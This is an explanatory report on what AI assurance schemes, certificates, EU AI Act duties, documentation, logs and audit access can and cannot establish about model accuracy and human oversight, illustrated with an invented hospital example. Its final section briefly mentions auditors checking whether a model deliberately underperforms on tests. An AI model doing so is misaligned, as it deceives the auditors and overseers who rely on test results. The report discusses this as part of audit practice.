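# What AI assurance and audit frameworks can and cannot guarantee about accuracy and human oversight

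## What is AI assurance, and what would count as a guarantee?

AI assurance means checking claims about an AI system against stated criteria and reporting to others how much confidence those claims deserve. It includes audits, certificates, tests, documentation reviews and monitoring after release. The word comes from accountancy, where outside professionals examine companies' statements on behalf of people who cannot examine them themselves. Similarly, a bank or hospital buying an AI system usually cannot see how the developer built it, and has to decide how far to rely on the developer's account.

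Some definitions of AI assurance are broader than others. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, written by KPMG auditors and published in Compact, reserves the term for an independent auditor's evaluation against predefined criteria. *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, applies it to any technique for measuring the quality or trustworthiness of AI products, services, organisations or professionals. *AI assessments*, a joint paper by the accountants' professional body ACCA and the audit firm EY, notes that policy texts sometimes use "assurance", "audit", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and that "audit" sometimes covers investigative journalism.

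An invented example, figures included, helps distinguish the terms. A hospital uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) to draft 10,000 discharge summaries a month, the letters from which patients' family doctors learn what happened on the ward and which medicines to continue. Of the drafts, 2%, or 200 a month, contain a material error, meaning a mistake large enough to change what a reasonable reader would do. A hospital doctor, the reviewer, signs each summary before it goes out. The company that developed the model is its provider, and the hospital is its deployer. Hospital staff know the 2% figure only if someone has measured it.

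### Who claims, who checks and who relies

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is a general standard that accountants use for checking things other than financial accounts. It is still in force, with narrow amendments on the use of outside experts applying from 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). It is not specific to AI, but ACCA and EY suggest that a practitioner could use it, for example, to check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI.

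Every engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the practitioner's report. In the hospital's case, the provider might state that 2% of October's drafts contained a material error. An audit firm would check the statement, and the hospital's managers and insurer would act on the firm's report. The users or a legislature can hire the firm, but so can the management of the company under examination.

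The practitioner also needs something definite to examine and a basis for judging it, which the IAASB calls the underlying subject matter and the criteria. For the hospital, the subject matter is October's drafts, and the criteria are the rules for what counts as a material error and who decides. Applying the criteria to the drafts gives the 2% figure that the practitioner reports on.

Suitable criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. Two sets of criteria can still give different answers about the same thing. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Likewise, a hospital that counts a missing allergy as an error will report a different error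 rate for identical drafts than one that counts only wrong statements.

A claim like "the system is trustworthy" fails at this stage. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, and ACCA and EY warn that vague and subjective criteria can make it difficult to provide any assurance. The usual remedy is to narrow the claim. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a system, a practitioner may examine that aspect alone, and may then need to state in the report that the rest was not examined. Even so, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system. Desai has a commercial interest as head of a firm that sells AI assurance, but the point also follows from the IAASB's rules.

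### First-, second- and third-party checks

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies, defines the standard terms for who does the checking. A first-party check is one that a provider carries out on its own product or that an organisation carries out on itself. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital trying out a model before buying it. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing a first-party check, so "external" does not mean the same as "third-party".

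An audit, in the ISO/IEC sense, is a process of gathering relevant information about a product, service, process or management system and evaluating it objectively to determine how far specified requirements are met. An organisation's own staff or outsiders can do one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for examining a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and keeps "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind those outcomes. The broad sense is safer to assume when reading other documents, because a system described only as "audited" may not have had any of its outputs examined.

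Certification is a third party's statement that something meets specified requirements, typically those of a named standard. A provider's statement that its own product meets them is called a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or other assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. It adds no direct evidence about the AI system. These distinctions already matter in policy. A White House accord released on 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but, as Desai points out, leaves open who qualifies and what independence requires.

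### Limited and reasonable assurance

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can give two levels of assurance, which differ in how much engagement risk the practitioner accepts. Engagement risk is the risk of drawing an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the practitioner reduces that risk until it is acceptably low and gives a positive opinion, typically "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts more risk, does less work and states the conclusion negatively, typically that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity materially breached that law.

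Reasonable assurance can require much more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance, a practitioner may rely on interviews with staff and comparisons of trends, and may examine fewer items. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls and do more than ask the people in charge to confirm that the controls are in place. If the conclusion depends on those controls working, the practitioner must test that too. A limited-assurance report must state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been. The IAASB does not accept insufficient evidence for a positive opinion as a reason for switching from reasonable to limited assurance.

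Neither level is a probability. The IAASB notes that the level of assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to quantification, and that limited assurance can lie anywhere from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable. Someone who reads "reasonable assurance" as 95% certainty has supplied the number themselves. (The four AI Assurance Levels, which researchers have proposed for audits of the companies building the most advanced AI, are a separate scale.)

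Neither level guarantees correctness. The IAASB describes even reasonable assurance as "less than absolute assurance". Practitioners test a selection of items, most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and they use judgement in gathering and weighing it. Internal controls also have limits.

The conclusion also concerns the past. A practitioner has no duty to keep examining the subject matter after the date of the report, and the IAASB suggests that a report on internal controls may need a warning that the finding does not carry over to future periods. This warning matters more for AI because a system's error rate can change after release. ACCA and EY say this change, called drift, can leave an assessment outdated and misleading. In the ISO/IEC glossary, verification confirms that a claim about results already obtained is truthful, while validation confirms only that a claim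 about an intended future use is plausible.

Suppose the audit firm gives reasonable assurance that the provider fairly stated its October error rate as 2%. The opinion is favourable and may be very well founded, but it supports the conclusion that about 200 of the hospital's October drafts were materially wrong.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and truth

"Correct" can mean several things, and a checker has to pick one. Accuracy is the share of a batch of outputs that match some reference. If reviewers compare 1,000 drafts with their own reading of each case and find no material error in 980, the model's accuracy on that batch is 98%. An output is faithful to its source if it agrees with the documents the system worked from. If a patient's notes give a dose of 50 mg and so does the draft, the draft is faithful on that point. An output is true if it agrees with the world. If a nurse mistyped the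 dose in the notes and the patient takes 25 mg, the draft is still faithful to the notes but is false.

A draft that gave 25 mg would be unfaithful to the notes and true by luck. More often, a departure from the notes is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement the model produces. An auditor who compares drafts with notes will find many hallucinations, but is measuring faithfulness, whatever the result is called in the report. To find the mistyped dose, someone has to check with the patient or the pharmacy.

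### Three kinds of claim

The claims people make about AI systems, and ask assurance providers to support, come in three kinds. A process claim is that people followed a procedure. A rate claim is that someone measured how often the system errs, and got a certain figure. An output claim is that one particular answer is right. About the invented hospital, one of each would be:

- **Process:** a doctor signed every one of October's 10,000 summaries, as hospital policy requires.
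- **Rate:** 2% of October's drafts contained a material error.
- **Output:** the summary for the patient who went home from bed 12 on Tuesday contains no material error.

Existing forms of assurance mostly support the first two kinds of claim. ACCA and EY sort them into governance assessments, which look at policies, processes and personnel; performance assessments, which measure qualities such as accuracy; and conformity assessments, which compare a system with laws or standards, as the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Governance assessments support process claims, performance assessments support rate claims, and conformity assessments support whichever kind the law or standard calls for. Compact similarly separates testing the controls around a system from testing the system's behaviour. None of these assessments qualifies the assessor to vouch for an individual case, such as the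 patient from bed 12.

A true process claim does not imply a low error rate. All 10,000 signatures can be in place whether the doctors read the drafts closely or signed them unread, and whether the model errs in 2% of drafts or 10%. Kim and colleagues build their assurance framework on the reasonable expectation that careful procedures reduce errors. They do not try to establish the causal link, which they say would take long-running studies across many domains. They assess process and outcomes together, as "complementary but incomplete signals".

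Even a strict procedure does not establish how often errors occur. If two pharmacists independently checked every dose against the patient's chart, dosing errors would probably be rare. How rare would depend on how well the pharmacists checked, and someone would have to measure that.

A rate claim does not imply an output claim either. If 2% of 10,000 drafts contain errors, 200 drafts are wrong, but the rate does not identify which ones. It may also be the wrong probability for a given patient. Suppose that 9,000 of the month's patients had simple stays, with errors in 1% of their drafts, and 1,000 had complicated stays, with errors in 11%. That makes 90 + 110 = 200 errors, or 2% overall, but a doctor signing for a complicated patient faces more than five times that risk. Only an error rate of zero across all 10,000 drafts would imply the output claim for every draft, and to establish that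 rate someone would have to check each one.

Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce harm. Claims about it fall into the same categories. "A doctor signed the summary" is a process claim. A statement of the doctors' catch rate, the share of wrong drafts they detect and correct, is a rate claim. "On Tuesday the doctor corrected the dose in this summary" is an output claim. If the hospital's catch rate were 50%, 100 materially wrong summaries would go out each month under a doctor's signature, even if no doctor introduced a material error into a correct draft.

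### What a guarantee would take

People use "guarantee" to mean two things. One is a promise to pay or put things right if a claim turns out to be false. A provider could attach that promise to any of the three kinds of claim, but it would not make a wrong summary correct. A certificate does not automatically include such a promise. ISO and IEC note that a statement of conformity provides no contractual or legal guarantee "of itself".

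In the stronger sense, a guarantee is evidence that rules out error. The hospital could come close to this for the process claim about signatures by keeping a complete log that nobody can alter. For a rate claim, sampling can at most put an upper limit on the error rate, at a stated level of confidence, for a stated set of drafts over a stated period. For the patient from bed 12, someone would have to compare that patient's summary with the facts, using a method that could not miss a material error. The doctor's signature would meet that standard only if the doctors' catch rate were 100%.

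## What does a certificate or a legal conformity mark attest?

A provider selling an AI system to a hospital may present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or, in the European Union, a CE marking. The certificate attests that the provider manages its AI work as the standard requires. The CE marking is the manufacturer's sign that the system meets EU legal requirements, including one on accuracy, but neither the marking nor the certificate sets a maximum error rate.

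### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. A management system consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to set objectives and try to meet them, so "system" here refers to how the organisation works, not to the AI. Companies have long held the same type of certificate for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001).

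To conform, the invented hospital's provider would first decide which of its products and departments the management system covers. Its leaders would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff would assess the risks of the summary-writing model, including its possible effects on patients, and choose controls to reduce those risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on subjects from data quality to event logs, and the provider has to justify in writing any it leaves out. It then has to run the controls, keep records, monitor the results, audit itself and report to management. When something goes wrong, it has to fix the problem, look for the cause and check whether the fix worked.

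A certifier examines all this in two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In stage one, auditors read the documentation and judge whether the provider is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff, watch them work and check records to see whether the provider does what its documents describe and whether the arrangements are effective. If the provider updated its model 40 times last year, an auditor might pick five updates and ask for the test report and approval for each. The number is largely up to the auditor. Because auditors see only a sample, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client that there is some uncertainty in their evidence. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

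The auditor samples the provider's records, but the procedure does not require anyone to compare a sample of discharge summaries with patients' notes.

The certificate names the organisation and the activities in scope, for example "development of clinical documentation software". A certificate held by the provider does not cover how the hospital's doctors review the drafts. Certifiers must forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

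ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for the certifiers, including what audit teams must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. An accreditation body can check a certifier against these requirements, which gives the hospital some reason to trust the auditors' competence. But the accreditation body examines the certifier, the certifier examines the provider's management system, and neither has to measure how often the model errs. Compact calls ISO/IEC 42006 a valuable step but notes that it does not cover assurance of individual AI systems. It concludes that the two standards alone cannot provide the level of assurance that the EU AI Act requires.

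### Why a certified provider's model can still err often

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves performance targets to the organisation. One of the controls in its annex calls for documented test methods and criteria but sets no numerical threshold. Suppose the provider decides to release any version of its model that makes material errors in at most 3% of test drafts. It tests the current version, finds such errors in 2%, files the report and releases the model. The provider conforms on this point even though the hospital receives 200 wrong drafts a month.

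Suppose the provider's limit is 1%. The 2% result exceeds it, but the provider can still conform if staff record the breach, look for the cause and follow their procedure for versions that miss the target. A competitor whose model makes errors in only 0.5% of drafts could fail the audit on the same requirement if it never documented a test.

Auditors can object to a provider's target. For example, they could object if the provider's impact assessment described wrong doses as life-threatening but its release limit allowed errors in 10% of drafts, with no further safeguard. This objection would rest on a mismatch between two of the provider's own documents. If the provider's test missed most of the errors, the documents would match and the auditors might have nothing to object to.

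### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, while the EU AI Act imposes legal duties on particular AI systems, the heaviest on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

The hospital's summary writer might not be on the list. It would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU device law, which depends largely on what the provider intends it to do. Software that only drafts paperwork is less likely to qualify than software that recommends treatment.

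Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no numerical threshold. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and one number would probably not suit both a CV sorter and a surgical robot. Article 15 instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

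The declaration gives the buyer a claimed accuracy rate, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. The rate's usefulness depends on the metric. Suppose each of the hospital's 10,000 drafts has 20 sentences, and each of the 200 bad drafts contains one wrong sentence. The provider could declare that 98% of drafts are free of material error, or that 99.9% of sentences are, since 200 sentences out of 200,000 are wrong. Both figures correctly describe the same model. The provider must name the metric, so the hospital can at least tell which figure it is reading.

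### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For some systems this is a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
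|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification | The provider may do so if it has fully applied harmonised standards or specifications adopted by the Commission; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other stand-alone systems, such as those for exam scoring, recruitment or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as surgical robots | Whoever the law on that product requires, typically a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

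The Act calls the provider's own assessment "internal control". The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements that apply to it, including those on accuracy and human oversight. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

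In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, internal control is a first-party check. The CE marking on a CV sorter is therefore based on the provider's own judgement that the sorter is accurate enough, unless a public authority inspects it later. Providers have a reason to be careful because false declarations carry legal penalties, but no outsider has to review the test results before the system is used on applicants.

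A notified body can examine a system much more closely. Under the Act's procedure for biometric systems, it assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can obtain the data used to train and test the model. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must run adequate tests itself. Its certificate lasts up to four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Even this procedure ends in a judgement that the system's accuracy is appropriate for its purpose, and a system that identifies people at a distance will still misidentify some of them at that level of accuracy.

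### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

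According to Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates becomes subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly. A system used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer that buys a CV sorter in 2027 could therefore still be using it in 2031 without it ever having undergone a conformity assessment.

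One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. These are European standards, and once the EU's Official Journal has cited one, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

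That standard is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. It is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, but written to fit the Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, explains that the presumption concerns Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its model is accurate enough under Article 15. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no presumption at all. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the harmonised standards, and Smith notes that the EU's AI Office indicated in 2024 that it did not fully match the Act.

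The EU institutions justified the postponement by citing the missing standards and the work of setting up national authorities. Their concern about standards was reasonable, since a provider who met the original August 2026 date would have had no harmonised standard to follow. But these standards are voluntary, and providers can show compliance without them, though with less legal certainty.

Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* for changing too little. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because, in her view, Brussels has only given itself more time. The opposite objection is that, for 16 more months, providers can sell systems that screen people for jobs and loans without declaring how accurate they are.

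Both objections have some force, and for accuracy, much depends on how the standards bodies use the extra time. Agreed measurement methods would let buyers compare providers' declared accuracy figures. If CEN and CENELEC miss another deadline, providers will have little guidance beyond the word "appropriate" when December 2027 arrives.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Some private schemes require outsiders to test the AI system itself. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. AIUC is a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The certification combines AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, with a SOC 2 examination, according to The Professions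 Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over its information systems, such as the rules on who can open patient data. According to the Control Institute's *Attestation Standards*, the report covers only the controls in scope and a stated period, and it is neither a certification nor a guarantee. The SOC 2 criteria include an optional category on whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but the accountants test the company's controls and do not measure a language model's error rate. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA opened a consultation on the criteria in October, so they may soon change.

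The tests of outputs come from AIUC-1. AIUC set out the July 2026 version of the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Four of its requirements bear on hallucinations:

- The provider must have safeguards against hallucinated outputs, such as fact-checking, citations or warnings on uncertain answers.
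- Outside experts must test for hallucinations at least every three months.
- The provider must have a plan, with named owners, for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss.
- The provider must list the changes to the AI system that need approval, and name the person accountable for each.

The July version sets no maximum hallucination rate. The testers define the scope and method according to the provider's own list of risks, and the provider documents the results and any fixes. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change large enough to need approval. If the hospital's provider measured performance as accuracy, a fall from 98% to 90% would be smaller than that, yet wrong drafts would rise from 200 to 1,000 a month.

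Accredited auditors examine the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring tests and issues the certificate. Fin, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that it is valid for 12 months and that keeping it requires testing at least every three months. This testing is much more frequent than the yearly ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which matters for models that providers update often. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

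Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller chooses which agent, tools and data to submit for certification. A certificate with a vague scope may not cover the product the buyer will use. AIUC writes the standard and sells the insurance that certification makes possible, which gives it a commercial interest in certifying. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC.

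Quarterly testing could support a claim about a system's failure rate, because someone outside the provider runs the system and can count its failures. But a buyer may not learn that rate. According to *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' online copy of the requirement, the hallucination test is mandatory for text-generating systems, and the required evidence is a report of the results. The public usually sees much less than that report. When KPMG (2026) announced AIUC-1 certification for one of its AI agents, it reported more than 900 technical tests, including some for hallucinations, but not how many the agent failed. A hospital would need the full report, and would then have to check whether the test cases resembled its own patients.

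AIUC argues in its submission that neither "certification" nor "assurance" should imply a guarantee of safety, and that provider-level certificates do not show that a customer has configured and controlled a system properly. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, so it had little reason to understate what a certificate is worth.

### URAC's health care accreditation

URAC, an American organisation that accredits health care companies, runs a programme for AI in health care. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), an account of going through the programme, describes its purpose as trustworthy AI governance in health care workflows and decisions. URAC accredits organisations that develop or use AI, so its accreditation is more like a certificate in ISO/IEC terms.

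For the hypothetical hospital, URAC's programme has an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 because it is specific to healthcare. But it still attests to sound governance, which is a claim about process, so a hospital that wants to know its error rate has to ask for test results or measure the rate itself.

### The case for certifying the process

Supporters of process standards argue that these standards turn general duties into something an outsider can check. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents this as the benefit of EN 18286 for consumers, because the standard translates legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) makes a similar case, naming risk management, traceability and human oversight. BSI sells the standard, but the argument can be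 judged without relying on BSI's word.

Suppose a family doctor complains about a wrong dose in one of the hospital's discharge summaries. A provider without a management system may have no record of which version of the model wrote the draft, and nobody responsible for finding out. A provider that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 should have assigned that responsibility in advance. It has to deal with the error, look for its cause, consider whether similar errors exist elsewhere and keep a record of what it did, which an outside auditor can ask to see at the next annual audit. This does not make the original summary correct, but it makes it more likely that one complaint leads to a fix that protects other patients.

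Process certificates also stay relevant longer than test results when the technology changes. An update can make a measured error rate obsolete, but a rule that staff must test every new version before release still applies. Without such a rule, the hospital might have no current error rate to ask for.

But the duty to correct errors begins only when someone finds one. The hospital has 200 wrong drafts a month, and the provider's procedures can deal only with those found by a doctor, a patient or the provider's own tests. If the doctors sign most of the drafts without reading them, a certified provider may receive very few complaints, and its records will make the system look as if it works well.

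## What can documents, logs and access let an outsider see?

Complaints reveal only the errors that someone noticed, so a hospital or regulator that wants to know more has to investigate. It can read the provider's documents, go through records of what the system did, or have an expert test the model directly. How much the hospital or regulator learns depends on what the provider has written down and what it agrees or is required to show.

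### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Public documentation of AI models grew out of two papers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that the makers of a dataset answer a standard list of questions about it, such as why they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it does not suit. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a similar short document for a trained model, giving its intended uses, the data and metrics its developers tested it with, and separate results for groups or conditions where performance might differ.

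A datasheet could help the invented hospital by showing that the training letters came only from adult wards, which would be a warning to anyone planning to use the model for children. A model card could help by giving separate error rates for simple and complicated stays.

System cards came later and also cover the product around the model, including filters and the tools the model can use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish them with their major releases, and some run to more than 100 pages of results from tests for dangerous capabilities, misuse and unwanted behaviour. Google calls its equivalent a model card, so a document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it covers.

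All of these are first-party statements unless an outsider checks them. Kim and colleagues list datasheets and model cards among the tools for responsible AI. Organisations have found the field's methods hard to apply to real systems, partly because so many of the methods focus on technical stages and technical staff.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30, the model itself; and 36, its use after release.

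Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public material with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney last at 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

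The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour because the researchers replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The detailed results are more useful than the totals for judging accuracy. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a model had already seen some of the answers. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing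 basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues conclude that model cards and technical reports generally leave out such essential information.

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whatever the disclosure reveals about its model. IBM's score of 95 is therefore no evidence that its model would make fewer errors in discharge summaries than xAI's model would.

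### Technical documentation under the AI Act

The EU AI Act will require far more detail from providers of high-risk systems once its postponed duties take effect. The minimum contents of the technical documentation, set out in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, an online copy of that part of the Act, include:

- the system's purpose and version, and how the provider developed it, including any pre-trained model from another company;
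- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- the test procedures and test data, with reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed;
- the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and why the chosen metrics suit the system;
- the human oversight the system needs, and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

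If the hospital's summary writer counted as high-risk, this file would help an expert judge the provider's claim of 98% accuracy. The file should show how the provider chose its test drafts and defined an error. An expert might notice that the provider had tested the model only on short, simple hospital stays.

However, the hospital has no general right to see the file. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file is meant to demonstrate compliance and give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess that compliance. The hospital gets the instructions for use, which state the declared accuracy. If the provider assesses the system itself, an outsider might never read the full documentation. Small and medium-sized companies may provide the information in a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms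 known as small mid-caps.

### What a log can settle

Technical documentation describes a system in general. To find out what happened to one patient, an investigator needs a log, which the system records automatically as it runs. Under *Article 12* of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events throughout their life, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system's operation and trace what it did. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

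The hospital could keep a much fuller log, including copies of each draft and the notes the model received. Suppose the log shows that version 4.2 of the model drafted the summary for the patient from bed 12 at 14:10 on Tuesday, and that a named doctor signed it unchanged at 14:31. A week later, the family doctor questions the 50 mg dose in the summary, and a pharmacist confirms that the patient takes 25 mg. If the logged notes give 50 mg, the mistake was already in the notes. If they give 25 mg, the model introduced the mistake and the hospital doctor missed it. The provider can then test version 4.2 on similar notes and look for other patients with the same problem.

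The log alone could not have shown which dose was right. A pharmacist had to settle that, and without the family doctor's question perhaps nobody would have asked. The log also doesn't show that the hospital doctor read the draft. The doctor could have spent the 21 minutes before the signature reviewing it carefully, or could have spent 20 of them on another ward and then signed it quickly.

But an auditor could use a full log to measure an error rate. The log pairs every draft with its notes, so doctors could compare the two for a sample of October's 10,000 drafts. This would measure how often drafts are unfaithful to their notes, but not how often they are untrue, because the notes themselves can be wrong.

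Researchers disagree about how much the EU AI Act requires a log to contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together. It proposes that logs also record when authority passed between person and system, how people exercised oversight and who was responsible for the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reads the logging duty more narrowly, arguing that a bare log may satisfy part of it without showing that effective oversight was possible, which a separate article of the Act covers.

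The narrower reading fits the text better, because the Act explicitly requires logs to identify the verifiers only for remote biometric identification. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise treats logging and oversight as separate duties. It also cites a standard from the software security non-profit OWASP, under which audit logs of certain actions should record who approved them, when and with what outcome. A hospital could ask for this detail in its contract even while the Act's meaning is disputed.

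The necessary records may be in different places. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up a logging tool in about 32 person-hours. Its staff could trace the model's inputs and outputs, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who checked the result. Identifying individuals would have required changing how users log in, and might have conflicted with data privacy. If the hospital's provider kept a log like this, an investigator would have to match it with the hospital's record of signatures. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that when a system runs across several outside services, there may be no single organisation with the complete record.

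Logs may also disappear long before the documentation does. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, 20 times the six-month minimum for logs. If a patient's injury were discovered after eight months, the hospital might still be able to get a description of the model but have no record of what the model wrote.

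### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An auditor who can run the system depends less on the provider's records. With black-box access, the auditor supplies inputs and sees only the outputs. For the hospital's model, the auditor could submit 1,000 sets of notes and ask doctors to check the drafts for errors. The auditor could then estimate the error rate for similar notes, but would learn little about why the errors occur or how the model would handle very different notes.

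Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals. The auditor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and find it split almost evenly between "25" and "50". They might also switch off a filter that blocks implausible doses, to see how far the low error rate depends on it. The boundary between grey-box and black-box access is not fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes word probabilities and switchable safety filters in the lowest of its four levels of access.

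White-box access means full access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and to the values it computes as it processes an input. With this access, auditors can search for inputs that cause failures, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming on tests, and train it further to check for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. But they still can't confirm that the summary is true, because the weights don't show which dose the patient from bed 12 really takes.

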